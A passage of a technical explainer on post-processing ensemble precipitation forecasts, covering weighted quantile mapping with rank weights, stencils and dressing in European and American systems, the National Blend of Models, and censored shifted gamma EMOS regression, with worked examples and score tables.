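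*Taking into account the rank of a member within the ensemble* (2006), a conference abstract, proposes adding rank weights to the best-member method, which dresses every member with past errors of the member nearest the observation. A later version of that method scaled the errors to give the right total variance, but it failed when the members were already too far apart, because dressing can only widen a forecast. The abstract proposes giving each rank its own weight and error distribution. Larger weights for the middle ranks can narrow the forecast.

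### Fitting an 11-member histogram to a 51-member ensemble

The reforecast histogram has 11 bins and so provides only 11 weights, but the live ensemble has 51 members. Gascón and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the 11 weights and divided it into 51 parts, one for each member.

They used the beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and has the density

f(q) = q^(α−1) (1 − q)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

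Here q is a member's relative position in the sorted ensemble, and B(α, β) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The curve is U-shaped if α and β are both below 1, flat if both equal 1, and single-peaked if both are above 1.

The fit uses the method of moments, which chooses α and β to match a mean and a variance. Each of the 11 ranks gets the midpoint of its share of the interval, aᵢ = (i − 0.5)/11. The weighted mean and variance are

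q̄ = Σ wᵢ aᵢ

s² = (10/11) Σ wᵢ (aᵢ − q̄)²

and the parameters follow from them:

α = q̄²(1 − q̄)/s² − q̄

β = α(1 − q̄)/q̄

The weight of the jth of 51 members is the area under the curve between (j − 1)/51 and j/51.

An invented histogram, for example, has weights of 0.20, 0.09, 0.07, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.15. Its mean is 0.485 and its variance is 0.103, so α = 0.69 and β = 0.73. In the 51-member ensemble, the lowest member gets a weight of 5.2%, the middle one 1.6% and the highest 4.2%, compared with 2.0% each if the members were weighted equally.

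Two parameters cannot reproduce every detail of 11 weights. Dividing the same curve into 11 parts gives the lowest rank a weight of 15% instead of the original 20%, so the fit loses some of the extra weight at the ends. Gascón and colleagues compared their fitted histograms with the originals and judged the fits reasonable.

The factor of 10/11 has the useful side effect of keeping the 51 weights nearly equal when the 11-member ensemble is calibrated, with α and β both 0.98. Such an ensemble would have weights of about 12.5% for the lowest and highest members and 8.3% for each of the others. Without the factor, the fit would turn these into a noticeable U shape.

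The American system did not need this resizing because Hamill, Stovern and Smith built their histograms from two years of test forecasts with 31 members, the same number as the live ensemble. But this record was much shorter than the 20 years used in Europe. A Python script by Hamill (2021) reduces the resulting noise by smoothing the interior weights with a Savitzky-Golay filter, which fits short polynomial curves to neighbouring values. The smoothed weights can follow irregular shapes that a beta distribution would miss.

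### Turning the weights back into forecast amounts

Some users need equally likely members. A river model, for example, usually runs once for each member, and its users may want to count the resulting floods without tracking weights. The European test also combined members from two ensembles and weighted them all equally.

Gascón and colleagues therefore applied a second quantile mapping to transfer the effect of the weights to the amounts. The formula is the same as before, but F_f is now the distribution of today's mapped members with equal weights, and F_o is the distribution of the same members with the closest-member weights. Both consist of a fraction of zeros and a gamma distribution for the wet amounts.

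In the five-member example, again with the gamma's shape parameter fixed at 1, equal weights give a fraction of zeros of 0.20 and a mean wet amount of 5.5 mm. Weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.15 change these to 0.30 and 5.1 mm. The 6 mm member has a cumulative probability of 0.73 in the equal-weight distribution, a probability that corresponds to 4.9 mm in the weighted distribution.

Mapping all five members this way changes 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12 mm to about 0, 0.2, 2.1, 4.9 and 10.4 mm. This lowers their unweighted average from 4.4 mm to 3.5 mm, close to the weighted average of the original amounts (3.6 mm).

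The probabilities match less closely. Only one of the five new members has at least 5 mm, so counting gives 20% instead of 32%. With five members, the counted probability can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. With 51 members, the steps are about 2 points, so most of this error disappears. Some remains because the gamma curves only approximate the two distributions.

With U-shaped weights, the second mapping usually moves the outer members further apart. The fitted gamma distribution has no upper limit, so the highest member can end up wetter than any original member. This partly overcomes the limit of using weights alone, but its new amount depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

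### Other methods that use weights

QM+W assigns weights to positions in the sorted ensemble, so a member that is the wettest one day and the driest the next gets a different weight each day. This makes sense for an ensemble such as ECMWF's, whose perturbed members are statistically interchangeable, because member 17's past errors are no more useful for predicting its error today than any other perturbed member's.

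Other methods weight whole models. Bayesian model averaging gives each model's forecast its own probability distribution and weights it by how much the model contributed to forecast skill during a training period. *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Bayesian Model Averaging*, by Sloughter, Raftery and colleagues, applies this method to rainfall. A model that contributed more keeps its larger weight whether its forecast is the wettest or the driest that day.

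*A barycenter-based approach for the multi-model ensembling of subseasonal forecasts* (2023) also weights models, combining the ECMWF and American ensembles to optimise either the CRPS or the proportion of skilful forecasts. The combinations generally beat both ensembles, even though ECMWF's was better than the American one overall. The best weights depended on the measure.

Forecasters can also weight the training cases. The simplest way is to use a 60-day window, which gives full weight to recent dates and none to older ones. In *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasts Based on Reforecast Analogs*, Hamill and Whitaker instead select past dates whose forecasts closely resemble today's, and use the weather observed on those dates to estimate the range of possible outcomes. Their method changes which past cases are used, whereas QM+W weights the members of today's ensemble.

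### The European test

Gascón and colleagues tested the raw ensemble, quantile mapping alone (QM) and weighted quantile mapping (QM+W) on 24-hour precipitation forecasts for June to August 2016. They scored forecasts one to ten days ahead at about 2,400 points, using the CRPS and thresholds of 0.1, 5 and 10 mm. The training data ended in 2015, so the test period was independent.

The study's main purpose was to find out how ECMWF should divide its computing between resolution and ensemble size. One member on an 18 km grid needed as much computing as four on a 29 km grid. The study compared five mixtures that needed equal computing, ranging from 50 fine-grid members to 200 coarse-grid members. The mixture with 40 members on each grid was generally the best, with or without post-processing. But calibration, especially QM+W, greatly reduced the differences between the mixtures, so the choice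 matters less to people who use calibrated forecasts.

Both QM and QM+W improved the average CRPS of every mixture, most clearly at short lead times. QM+W was better than QM, but only slightly at long lead times. *Parametric post-processing of dual-resolution precipitation forecasts* later scored the same forecasts over the last 52 days of the summer, as part of a comparison with regression. Over that period, QM and QM+W beat all the raw mixtures up to day 5 but had no advantage at days 7 and 10.

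Reliability improved most at day 1 for the 0.1 mm threshold, where the raw forecasts were worst. Mapping removed much of the surplus drizzle, and weighting improved reliability further. At longer lead times, the raw ensemble was much better calibrated, so there was less to correct. The reliability curves for 5 and 10 mm were also noisy at those lead times because one summer contains few such events.

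In the July case described earlier, QM+W reduced the area of high probabilities more than QM did. High values remained mainly where the members consistently forecast a lot of rain.

Both methods considerably improved resolution for light rain at day 1. At day 5, QM improved it somewhat, but at day 10 both methods made it worse, which offset part of the gain in reliability.

Relabelling probabilities the same way everywhere, as in the 100-day example, cannot reduce resolution as long as different probabilities stay different. QM and QM+W can reduce it because they apply different corrections at different places. A raw forecast of 40% might become 20% at one point and 50% at another. Resolution improves if that difference reflects real local errors, but if it comes from noise or poorly matched training data, the correction mixes wetter cases with drier ones and can reduce resolution.

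The scores also differed between regions. Gascón and colleagues compared the CRPS at each point and tested whether the differences were statistically significant. At day 1, post-processing significantly improved the scores across the whole area. At day 10, it still helped along northern European coasts and in the mountains of central Europe, but scores got worse over large areas. These areas were mostly in eastern Europe with QM and mostly in western Europe with QM+W.

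Gascón and colleagues suggest two causes for the loss of resolution but did not test either. Some mountainous or dry areas may lack good supplemental locations because no other grid points have similar terrain and rainfall. The weighting may also undo some of the benefit of the mapping. Poor supplemental locations would affect both QM and QM+W, so they could account for the losses that the two methods share, but they cannot easily explain why the affected region moved from east to west when the weighting was added. Weights pooled over all of Europe might explain that move if forecasts in the two regions were overconfident to different degrees.

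Pooled weights could also disturb the climatology that the mapping has matched. Suppose that at one grid point both the mapped members and the analyses reach 10 mm in 5% of cases. On days with a wet ensemble mean, the weights lower the chance of 10 mm. On drier days, they can raise it if the histogram is U-shaped, because the wettest member then gets more weight. The average chance stays at 5% only if these changes balance. They might balance over Europe as a whole but leave too much heavy rain in one region and too little in another. Gascón and colleagues acknowledge that weighting could damage the climatological distribution and leave how much this matters in practice to future research.

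The test covered one summer and one version of the model, and summer showers are hard to forecast. The test is good evidence that QM+W improves short-range forecasts of light rain, but weaker evidence about heavy rain or forecasts for the second week ahead.

### Finer classes in the American system

The later American version used more classes to address one weakness of the European design. Hamill, Stovern and Smith divided days into seven classes by their mapped ensemble mean, with boundaries at 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 2, 6 and 15 mm per six hours, because the histogram's shape varied considerably with the mean. They pooled data from the whole contiguous United States, using the calendar month in question and the months on either side.

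Stovern, Hamill and Smith then scored the forecasts after mapping, again after weighting, and again after dressing. For the chance of at least 0.254 mm in six hours, the raw probabilities below about 20% were too low, and mapping alone made this worse. Weighting and dressing corrected it. U-shaped weights would have this effect, because they raise the probability when only the wettest few members forecast rain.

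Most of the improvement in the Brier skill score came from the mapping, and weighting and dressing added only slightly to it. For forecasts of more than 10 mm in six hours, weighting and dressing improved reliability but apparently reduced resolution by nearly as much. In the cool season, forecasts for the first 48 hours were so reliable after mapping alone that there was little left to correct.

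Even this small gain may be slightly overstated, because Hamill, Stovern and Smith estimated the weights from the same two years of forecasts they used for the test. They found that leaving out one day at a time barely changed the histograms at short lead times, but this is a weak check, as it was for the CDFs.

None of the steps improved the reliability of forecasts for more than 25 mm in six hours, and the probabilities remained too high. Stovern and colleagues attribute this largely to the weighting. The top class includes every day with a mean above 15 mm, so a day with a mean of 16 mm gets the same weights as one with 60 mm. When they fitted beta distributions to the histograms, the shape kept changing as the mean increased, which suggests that the heaviest days need separate weights. But such days are rare, and beyond the first several days of the forecast even the existing top class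 did not always have enough cases for a stable histogram.

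## Adding nearby grid points and a spread around each member

Weights alone cannot extend a forecast beyond its outermost members, so the procedure that Hamill, Stovern and Smith proposed in 2023 for the National Blend of Models has two more steps. It adds mapped forecasts from nearby grid points to the ensemble before the weighting, and puts a small probability distribution around each value afterward.

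### The stencil of surrounding points

A model can predict a band of rain well but put it 40 km too far north. A point under the real band then gets a dry forecast, and if most members share the error, no correction at that point alone can recover the rain. The American system therefore uses each member's forecast at a 5 × 5 square of points, called a stencil, centred on the point of interest. With 31 members, this gives 31 × 25 = 775 values.

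The neighbouring points may be wetter or drier than the centre on average, so the system doesn't copy their amounts. It finds each forecast's percentile in the forecast climatology of its own point, then looks up that percentile in the analysed climatology of the centre. For a forecast f at stencil point k,

corrected value = F_o,centre⁻¹(F_f,k(f))

Suppose the centre point has the ten-day record used earlier, in which a 5 mm forecast is at the 70th percentile and becomes 2 mm. At a wetter neighbouring point, the same member forecasts 12 mm, which is at the 80th percentile there. The 80th percentile of the centre point's analyses is 4 mm, so the neighbour contributes 4 mm. Looking up 12 mm in the centre point's forecast record would have given 9 mm, which is too high because part of the 12 mm reflects the neighbour's wetter climate rather than heavier rain today.

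Stencil points add today's forecasts to the ensemble, whereas supplemental locations add past data to the CDFs.

Errors in position grow with lead time, so the stencil does too. The spacing between its points, in steps of the 3 km analysis grid, is

s = 12 + (L/18, rounded down)

where L is the lead time in hours. The points are 39 km apart for a one-day forecast and 75 km apart for a ten-day forecast, so the whole square grows from about 156 to 300 km across. (The article also describes the steps as 0.25° each. That would make the one-day square about 1,400 km from north to south, so 3 km is almost certainly the intended unit.) Hamill, Stovern and Smith tried several spacings and chose this rule as roughly the best for skill and for the balance between reliability and resolution.

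The 775 values contain far less information than 775 separate forecasts. If the 25 values from one member have a correlation of 0.9, they are equivalent to about 1.1 independent values. The stencil mainly spreads the forecast out. In the Gaussian model, suppose that the weather has an average correlation of 0.8 between two stencil points and 0.88 between a stencil point and the centre. An ensemble with c = 0.8 and r = 0.6 then has c = 0.64 and r = 0.53 across the stencil. Its spread rises from 0.2 to 0.36, its error variance stays close to 0.6, and its CRPS improves from 0.461 to 0.437. But if the ensemble was already calibrated, with c = r = 0.8, the same stencil worsens the CRPS from 0.252 to 0.275.

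The stencil can also make the probability of rain too low when the raw ensemble correctly forecasts a small storm. On 17 July 2019, a cluster of thunderstorms dropped 75 mm in six hours over eastern Missouri and Iowa. The raw one-day forecast gave around an 80% chance of rain near part of the area, and post-processing cut it to around 10%. Stovern and colleagues think the dry points in the stencil were the likely cause. If 80% of the members have rain, but each of those has it at only three of the 25 points, just under 10% of the 775 values are wet.

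Stovern and colleagues planned to use the 31 mapped members for river models, without the stencil. *Improving National Water Model ensemble streamflow predictions using post-processed precipitation forecasts*, a conference abstract by Stovern, Acharya and colleagues (2024), reports that post-processed rainfall can improve forecasts from NOAA's national river model.

### Oscillations in the closest-member histograms

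The weights come from closest-member histograms of all 775 sorted values. On days with a mapped mean above 15 mm, the counts in these histograms peak at 28/31, 29/31, 30/31 and 31/31 of the way up the ranks and dip in between.

Hamill, Stovern and Smith attribute the peaks to the stencil, not to a coding error. Areas of rain are usually larger than the stencil, so the 25 values from one member tend to be similar. Suppose the wettest member's values run from 30 to 34 mm and the next member's from 20 to 23 mm. These two blocks of values occupy ranks 751 to 775 and 726 to 750, with a 7 mm gap between them. An analysis that falls in the gap is closest to rank 750 if it is in the lower half and to rank 751 if it is in the upper half. Inside a block, neighbouring values may be only a fraction of a millimetre apart, so few analyses are closest to any one of them. The counts therefore peak where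 one block ends and the next begins, which in this example is at 750/775, or exactly 30/31.

The peaks appear only at the top because the wettest members are usually far apart. Lower down, the blocks overlap and the pattern disappears.

### Dressing the sorted values

Dressing goes back to Mark Roulston and Leonard Smith's 2003 paper *Combining dynamical and statistical ensembles*, which Hamill, Stovern and Smith cite for the theoretical justification of dressing. The paper's best-member method uses only the past errors of the member closest to the truth.

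Using the errors of all members to set the spread around each one would count uncertainty that the ensemble already includes. In a calibrated Gaussian ensemble, the members have variance 1 − c, which is already correct for the forecast. The error of a randomly chosen member has variance 2(1 − c), so adding such errors to every member would give a total variance of 3(1 − c), three times the correct value. The best member's errors are much smaller because they measure only the distance from the truth to the nearest member.

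In 2006, Vincent Fortin and colleagues proposed varying these errors with rank. A member in the middle of the ensemble has neighbours on both sides, so when it is closest to the truth, it is usually very close. The highest member has no neighbour above it, so it is the closest member whenever the true amount is higher, even if the gap is large.

The American system uses separate dressing statistics for the lowest value, the highest value and the values in between. For each of these groups, Hamill, Stovern and Smith collected the cases in which a value from the group was closest to the analysis. They sorted the cases by that value into bins 0.2 mm wide, calculated the mean and standard deviation of the analyses in each bin, and fitted straight lines to the results. As with the weights, they pooled data from the whole contiguous United States.

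For three-day forecasts in January, the fitted lines give these centres:

- If the lowest value is 4 mm, its distribution has a mean of about 3 mm.
- If the highest value is 15 mm, its distribution has a mean of about 20 mm.
- An intermediate value moves up by only about 1%, and its distribution is narrow.

The whole procedure for one grid point and lead time is then:

1. Map each member's forecasts at the 25 stencil points to the centre's analysed climatology.
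2. Sort the 775 values and calculate their mean.
3. Look up the rank weights for that mean, month and lead time.
4. Replace each value with a Gaussian distribution that depends on its rank and amount.
5. Add up the distributions, multiplying each by its weight.

The last step gives the forecast CDF:

P(rain ≤ x) = Σ w₍ᵢ₎ Φ((x − μ₍ᵢ₎) / σ₍ᵢ₎)

Here w₍ᵢ₎ is the weight of the ith sorted value, μ₍ᵢ₎ and σ₍ᵢ₎ are the mean and standard deviation of its dressing, and Φ is the CDF of the standard normal distribution.

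Five values are enough to show the effect. The means below follow the January rules without the 1% shift, and the standard deviations are invented.

| Mapped value (mm) | Weight | Mean of dressing (mm) | Standard deviation (mm) | Chance of at least 10 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.004 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 9 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 20 | 8 | 0.89 |

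Multiplying the last column by the weights and adding gives a 19% chance of at least 10 mm. The same calculation for other amounts gives:

| Event | Equal weights | Learned weights | Weights and dressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 mm | 60% | 50% | 48% |
| At least 10 mm | 20% | 15% | 19% |
| At least 20 mm | 0% | 0% | 7.5% |
| At least 30 mm | 0% | 0% | 1.6% |

Almost all the probability of extreme rain comes from the distribution around the highest value, so its shape matters. A Gaussian is symmetric, unlike rainfall errors. In the example, 16% of this distribution lies below 12 mm, where an analysis would be closer to the 9 mm value. Hamill, Stovern and Smith suggest that a gamma distribution might fit slightly better, but did not test one.

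### Two years of test forecasts

Stovern and colleagues tested the procedure on version 12 of the American ensemble, using forecasts started at 00:00 UTC each day from December 2017 to November 2019. They scored six-hour precipitation up to ten days ahead, at every tenth point of the 3 km grid. The reference for the Brier skill scores was a separate climatology for each point, month and six-hour period of the day. They reported results separately for the cool season (October to March) and warm season (April to September), and for the east and west of the country, divided at about 103°W.

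The absolute scores look low partly because forecasts for six hours at one 3 km point are harder than forecasts of daily totals over a larger area. The new version of the ensemble also appeared more reliable than its predecessor, which left less for post-processing to correct.

| Amount in six hours | Effect of mapping | Further effect of weighting and dressing |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.254 mm | Large gain in skill; high probabilities become reliable, but low ones get worse | Corrects the low probabilities; adds slightly to skill |
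| More than 10 mm | Clear gain in skill, mostly in the west | Improves reliability; adds little skill |
| More than 25 mm | Gain in skill, mostly in the west in the cool season; no gain in reliability | Little benefit |

For the lightest threshold, forecasts improved most in the eastern warm season, when the skill score of one-day forecasts rose from about 0.1 to 0.37 after all the steps. In the eastern cool season, it rose from 0.40 to 0.54. Winter rain and snow tend to cover larger areas, which the model can resolve better, so the raw forecasts had less room for improvement. Skill fell fastest with lead time in the eastern cool season, which went from the best scores at the shortest lead times to the worst by day 10.

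The gain from mapping generally shrank as lead time increased. Stovern and colleagues think this is because the raw ensemble's bias and lack of spread are greatest in the first few days, while the model is still adjusting to its starting conditions. Mapping still improved reliability for the lightest threshold out to ten days.

Skill at forecasting more than 10 mm disappeared sooner. In the cool season, the score was below 0.1 after six days even with mapping. In the western warm season, the raw forecasts generally had no skill. Mapping produced some skill at short lead times, but the score was close to zero after seven days. Most heavy summer rain in the west comes from small storms that the model cannot resolve.

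Raw forecasts of more than 25 mm had marginal skill up to three days ahead in the cool season and almost none in the warm season. Mapping notably improved cool-season scores in the west. Reliability did not improve, so the gain must have come from better resolution, meaning that the high probabilities were better located.

For example, in February 2019 a band of moist Pacific air brought more than 75 mm of rain in six hours to the San Gabriel Mountains in southern California. Post-processing raised the forecast probability of more than 25 mm over those mountains, even five days ahead. Heavy rain is common there when such air arrives, so the local climatology was a good guide to where the rain would fall.

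In July 2019, when the remains of Tropical Storm Barry were over the lower Mississippi Valley, the raw one-day forecast gave a chance of rain above 50% in places on the storm's northern edge that stayed dry. Mapping lowered this to between 0% and 30%. On the same day, the raw forecast gave no chance of rain in parts of Colorado and Wyoming where rain fell. Mapping extended low probabilities into some of these areas, and weighting and dressing raised them slightly. The stencil probably helped, because it lets a point with no forecast rain use the rain forecast at neighbouring points.

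The overlap between training and test data described earlier also affects the dressing statistics, which came entirely from the test forecasts. Hamill, Stovern and Smith point out that they saw small changes when they left out part of the data. They also argue that the data are still somewhat independent, because the test forecasts and the reforecasts had different starting conditions.

The argument about starting conditions applies only to the forecast CDFs, because the rainfall analyses for those two years were identical in training and testing. It doesn't apply to the weights and dressing. Training them on one year and testing them on the other would have been a stronger check. The overlap between training and testing data is unlikely to explain a rise in skill from 0.1 to 0.37, but it could explain part of the much smaller gain from weighting and dressing.

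### The National Blend in 2026

The operational National Blend does not use the full 2023 procedure. Version 5.0, which became operational on 5 May 2026 (NOAA, *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0*, 2026), still corrects precipitation with quantile mapping. The system is still called "Quantile Mapping and Dressing", but the National Weather Service's *National Blend of Models* page states that "no dressing is performed".

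| Step | Proposal of 2023 | National Blend 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 18 years of reforecasts | Previous 60 days, plus supplemental locations in the contiguous United States |
| CDFs | Splines, or gamma distributions where data are scarce | Gamma distributions |
| Stencil | 5 × 5 points | None |
| Weights | Depend on a value's rank | Depend on the model that produced the forecast |
| Dressing | Gaussian | None |

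Version 5.0 removed a smaller, nine-point stencil that earlier versions had used. *NBMv5.0 Overview* (Manikin and Rudack, 2025) describes the stencil as left over from when the Blend had fewer models and needed more members. The Blend now combines over a hundred inputs. Different models often misplace rain in different directions, so a large mixture may need a stencil less. According to *Configuration and Technical Details of Winter Suite* (Leone, 2026), removing the stencil also fixed a blocky appearance in the snow and ice forecasts, which use the mapped precipitation.

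The same upgrade brought back supplemental locations, which the 2023 proposal had dropped. It also sets six-hour amounts below 0.254 mm to zero in the training data to reduce false drizzle.

Earlier versions of the National Blend of Models weighted all inputs equally to calculate precipitation probabilities, which implies that they did not use closest-member weights. The new version gives fixed, larger weights to higher-resolution models, according to the National Weather Service's *Upgrade of National Blend of Models Guidance effective April 30, 2026* (2026). For snow and ice in the first few days, Leone lists a weight of 16% for one 3 km American model and 0.1% for each of ECMWF's 50 ensemble members. At longer lead times, when the high-resolution forecasts have ended, each ECMWF member gets 1%. These weights favour models that show finer detail but, unlike rank weights, do not correct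 overconfidence.

The main obstacle to a longer training record is a lack of past forecast data. According to the National Weather Service's *NBM Webinar Notes* (2026), the Blend's developers cannot yet store the history of so many inputs. Some inputs, including all the high-resolution models, have no reforecasts. The high-resolution models now have the most weight at short range, so reforecasts of the American ensemble alone would improve only a small part of the blend.

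The short record still causes trouble when the seasons change. *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)* (Manikin and Rudack, 2026) shows a forecast of the year's first heat wave in which a correction trained on late winter and spring raised temperatures that were already high. A July 2026 update, which dealt with temperature and dew point but not precipitation, added the current forecast to the training sample for the temperature mapping (National Weather Service, *Upgrade of the National Blend of Models (NBM) to version 5.0.14*, 2026).

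NOAA's experimental daily forecasts use the complete procedure, including the rank weights and the dressing, but only for the American ensemble's 00:00 UTC runs.

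## How regression-based post-processing learns from past pairs

Weighted quantile mapping corrects the amounts first, and uses the pairing of forecasts with outcomes only afterwards, to set the weights and the dressing. Regression uses the pairing from the start. Its most common form for ensembles is ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which turns the whole ensemble into one smooth probability distribution in three steps:

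1. Choose a family of distributions that suits the variable.
2. Write simple formulas, called links, that calculate the distribution's mean and variance from the ensemble.
3. Find the coefficients in those formulas that give the lowest mean CRPS over past forecast-analysis pairs.

For temperature the usual family is the normal distribution, and the links are

mean = a + b x̄

variance = c + d s²

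where x̄ is the ensemble mean and s² is the variance of the members. The coefficients a and b correct the bias. The other two convert the ensemble's spread into the uncertainty that past errors support, so they also correct underdispersion. If the spread has been no guide to the size of the errors, the fit sets d near zero and every forecast gets the same variance, c.

### A distribution for rain

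A normal distribution suits rain badly because many days have exactly zero and the wet amounts are skewed. Baran and Nemoda (2015), in *Censored and shifted gamma distribution based EMOS model for probabilistic quantitative precipitation*, adapted a distribution that Scheuerer and Hamill had used in a more complex method. The distribution starts as a gamma, which covers only positive amounts, and is shifted left by a distance δ so that part of it falls below zero. The total probability below zero becomes the probability of a dry day, a step called censoring. The method is called CSG EMOS, for censored, shifted gamma.

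In the version that *Parametric post-processing of dual-resolution precipitation forecasts* uses, the links for a single ensemble are

μ = a² + b² x̄

σ² = c² + d² x̄

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the gamma distribution before the shift. The squares keep both from going negative. The gamma's shape is μ²/σ² and its scale is σ²/μ. If G is its CDF, then

P(dry) = G(δ)

P(rain ≥ x) = 1 − G(x + δ), for x > 0

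Suppose the fit gives a² = 1, b² = 0.75, c² = 4, d² = 3 and δ = 1 mm, and today's ensemble mean is 4 mm.

1. The mean is 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 4 mm and the variance is 4 + 3 × 4 = 16 mm².
2. The shape is 4²/16 = 1 and the scale is 16/4 = 4 mm, so the gamma is again an exponential, with G(x) = 1 − e^(−x/4).
3. The chance of a dry day is 1 − e^(−1/4) ≈ 0.22, so the chance of rain is 78%.
4. The chance of at least 5 mm is e^(−6/4) ≈ 0.22.

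The same coefficients give these forecasts for other ensemble means:

| Ensemble mean (mm) | μ (mm) | σ² (mm²) | Chance of rain | At least 5 mm | At least 10 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 26% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 78% | 22% | 6% |
| 12 | 10 | 40 | 99% | 70% | 36% |

When every member is dry, the forecast still gives a 26% chance of rain, whereas the usual rule in quantile mapping leaves dry members dry. The forecast can also exceed the wettest member's amount, so the method needs no separate dressing step.

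To fit the coefficients, a computer calculates the CRPS of every past pair. For the 4 mm forecast above, the CRPS would be 0.76 mm if 2 mm fell and 1.21 mm if the day stayed dry. The computer adjusts the coefficients until no small change lowers the average CRPS. Scheuerer and Hamill had derived a formula for the CRPS of this distribution, which makes the search fast. Baran and Nemoda also tried maximum likelihood, which picks the coefficients that make the past outcomes most probable, but it gave worse forecasts on almost every score.

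The variance depends on the ensemble mean and not on the spread. An ensemble with every member at 4 mm therefore gets the same forecast as one with half its members at 0 mm and half at 8 mm. In both of the ensembles that Baran and Nemoda tested, basing the variance on the mean worked significantly better than basing it on the spread, and using both was no better than using the mean alone. Errors in rain forecasts grow with the amount of rain, so the mean is already a good guide to the uncertainty.

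### Why few coefficients need less data

CSG EMOS has only five parameters, and every past pair helps to estimate them. A past day with 3 mm of precipitation affects the forecast probability of 30 mm, because the links and the gamma form relate the two amounts. In quantile mapping, a fitted gamma CDF relates small and large amounts in a similar way, but an empirical CDF assumes no such relationship.

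The earlier example point, where 70% of days are dry and the wet amounts are exponential with a mean of 8 mm, illustrates the gain. Estimating the 99th percentile by counting days in a 60-day record gives a standard error of about 10 mm. A forecaster who knows that the wet amounts are exponential needs to estimate only the share of wet days and their mean amount, which reduces the standard error to 6.6 mm.

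The drawback of regression is that its assumptions may be wrong. If real rain has a heavier tail than the gamma distribution, the forecast chance of extremes will be too low, however long the record is. The links are straight lines, so they can make light forecasts drier and heavy ones wetter, but unlike quantile mapping, they can't correct a bias that changes direction several times.

Baran and Nemoda compared CSG EMOS with an EMOS model that uses a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution and with Bayesian model averaging that uses gamma distributions. They used an eight-member ensemble for the Pacific Northwest and an 11-member one for Hungary. The table gives the mean CRPS in millimetres.

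| Forecast | Pacific Northwest, 2008 | Hungary, winter 2010–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 2.929 | 0.485 |
| CSG EMOS | 2.252 | 0.465 |
| GEV EMOS | 2.283 | 0.477 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 2.357 | 0.532 |

The two EMOS models performed similarly in both places, so the exact shape of the distribution mattered less than the decision to post-process. The raw ensemble needed little correction in Hungary, where its range contained the observation 84.2% of the time, close to the 83.3% expected of a calibrated ensemble of that size. CSG EMOS improved the CRPS there by only 4%, and it was slightly worse than the raw ensemble at forecasting whether precipitation would exceed 5 or 7 mm. I wouldn't put much weight on the differences at those thresholds, because the test had only 394 wet observations.

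### Shrinking towards climatology

As with the Gaussian model, a regression forecast reduces to climatology when past forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes. In CSG EMOS, the fitted b and d are then close to zero, so every day gets nearly the same forecast.

Forecasts of moderate quality get a slope in between. If the ensemble mean averages 4 mm over the training period and reaches 12 mm on a wet day, the coefficients above give a μ of 10 mm. A less accurate model might get μ = 3.4 + 0.15 x̄, which gives 5.2 mm, and a useless one would get 4 mm. For these weaker models, the fit would also widen the distribution around μ. The same shrinkage toward the mean makes Bayesian joint probability modelling coherent.

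Wilks and Hamill (2007), in *Comparison of Ensemble-MOS Methods Using GFS Reforecasts*, show this shrinkage in real forecasts. They used logistic regression, which predicts the probability of an event directly, to forecast whether rainfall 6 to 10 days ahead would be in the lowest third of the climatology. Most of the forecast probabilities stayed close to one third. They were well calibrated but not very informative.

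EMOS has to estimate how far to shrink the forecast, and this estimate can be inaccurate. A short training window also changes what the forecast shrinks towards. With 30 days of training data, EMOS shrinks a poor forecast towards the weather of the past month, which may have been unusually wet or dry.

### Choosing the dates and places

Forecasters usually train EMOS on a rolling window of the most recent n days with known outcomes. The coefficients adapt to model upgrades without reforecasts, but they lag behind the seasons, just as a mapping trained on 60 days does. Baran and Nemoda tried windows of 20 to 100 days. The best length for the Pacific Northwest was 70 days, and for Hungary the scores improved little beyond 55 days.

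Those windows were long enough only because the fits were regional, with one set of coefficients for all stations. A local fit uses data from only one place, so it can correct errors specific to that place but gets just one pair a day. In *Calibration of ECMWF forecasts*, Richardson (2015) reports that local fits to ECMWF forecasts worked best with windows of 365 days for wind speed, 720 for temperature, and 1,816, or almost five years, for rain and cloud cover. These results come from joint work with Hemri and colleagues, reported in *Trends in the predictive performance of raw ensemble weather forecasts* (2014). They fitted EMOS separately at each station and found that its advantage over the raw ensemble stayed almost constant from 2002 to 2014, even as the model improved.

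Rain needs the longest window because dry pairs contain little information about rainfall amounts. Where 70% of days are dry, an 80-day window has about 24 wet outcomes and a 1,816-day window has about 545. But five years of live forecasts come from several versions of the model. Richardson reports periods in which calibration made a larger share of rain and cloud forecasts worse, possibly because of model upgrades.

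Semi-local fitting is a compromise that pools data from places with similar characteristics. Lerch and Baran (2015), in *Similarity-based semi-local estimation of EMOS models*, tested it on wind speed at 1,738 stations, mostly in Europe, with 80-day windows. In one version, they supplemented each station's data with data from the few stations most similar to it. In the other, they used a clustering algorithm to divide the stations into groups and fitted separate coefficients for each group.

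The algorithm was k-means. It describes each station by a list of numbers and starts with k provisional group centres. It assigns every station to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its stations, and repeats until the groups settle. Lerch and Baran used 24 numbers per station, 12 quantiles of the observed wind speed and 12 of the ensemble mean's errors. They recalculated the groups for every training window. These are the scores for their simplest model:

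| Training data | Mean CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|
| None (raw ensemble) | 1.058 |
| Regional, all stations | 0.957 |
| Local | 0.790 |
| Station plus the 2 nearest on the map | 0.873 |
| Station plus 4 with similar observed winds | 0.816 |
| Station plus 4 with similar forecast errors | 0.774 |
| Station plus 2 similar in both | 0.766 |
| 70 clusters, similar in both | 0.782 |

Adding the two nearest stations made the forecasts worse on balance, while adding stations with similar errors improved them. The American and European quantile mapping systems chose their supplemental locations by rainfall climatology, terrain and distance. Lerch and Baran suggest that a measure based on forecast errors might work better there too, though their evidence is about wind at stations, not rain on a grid.

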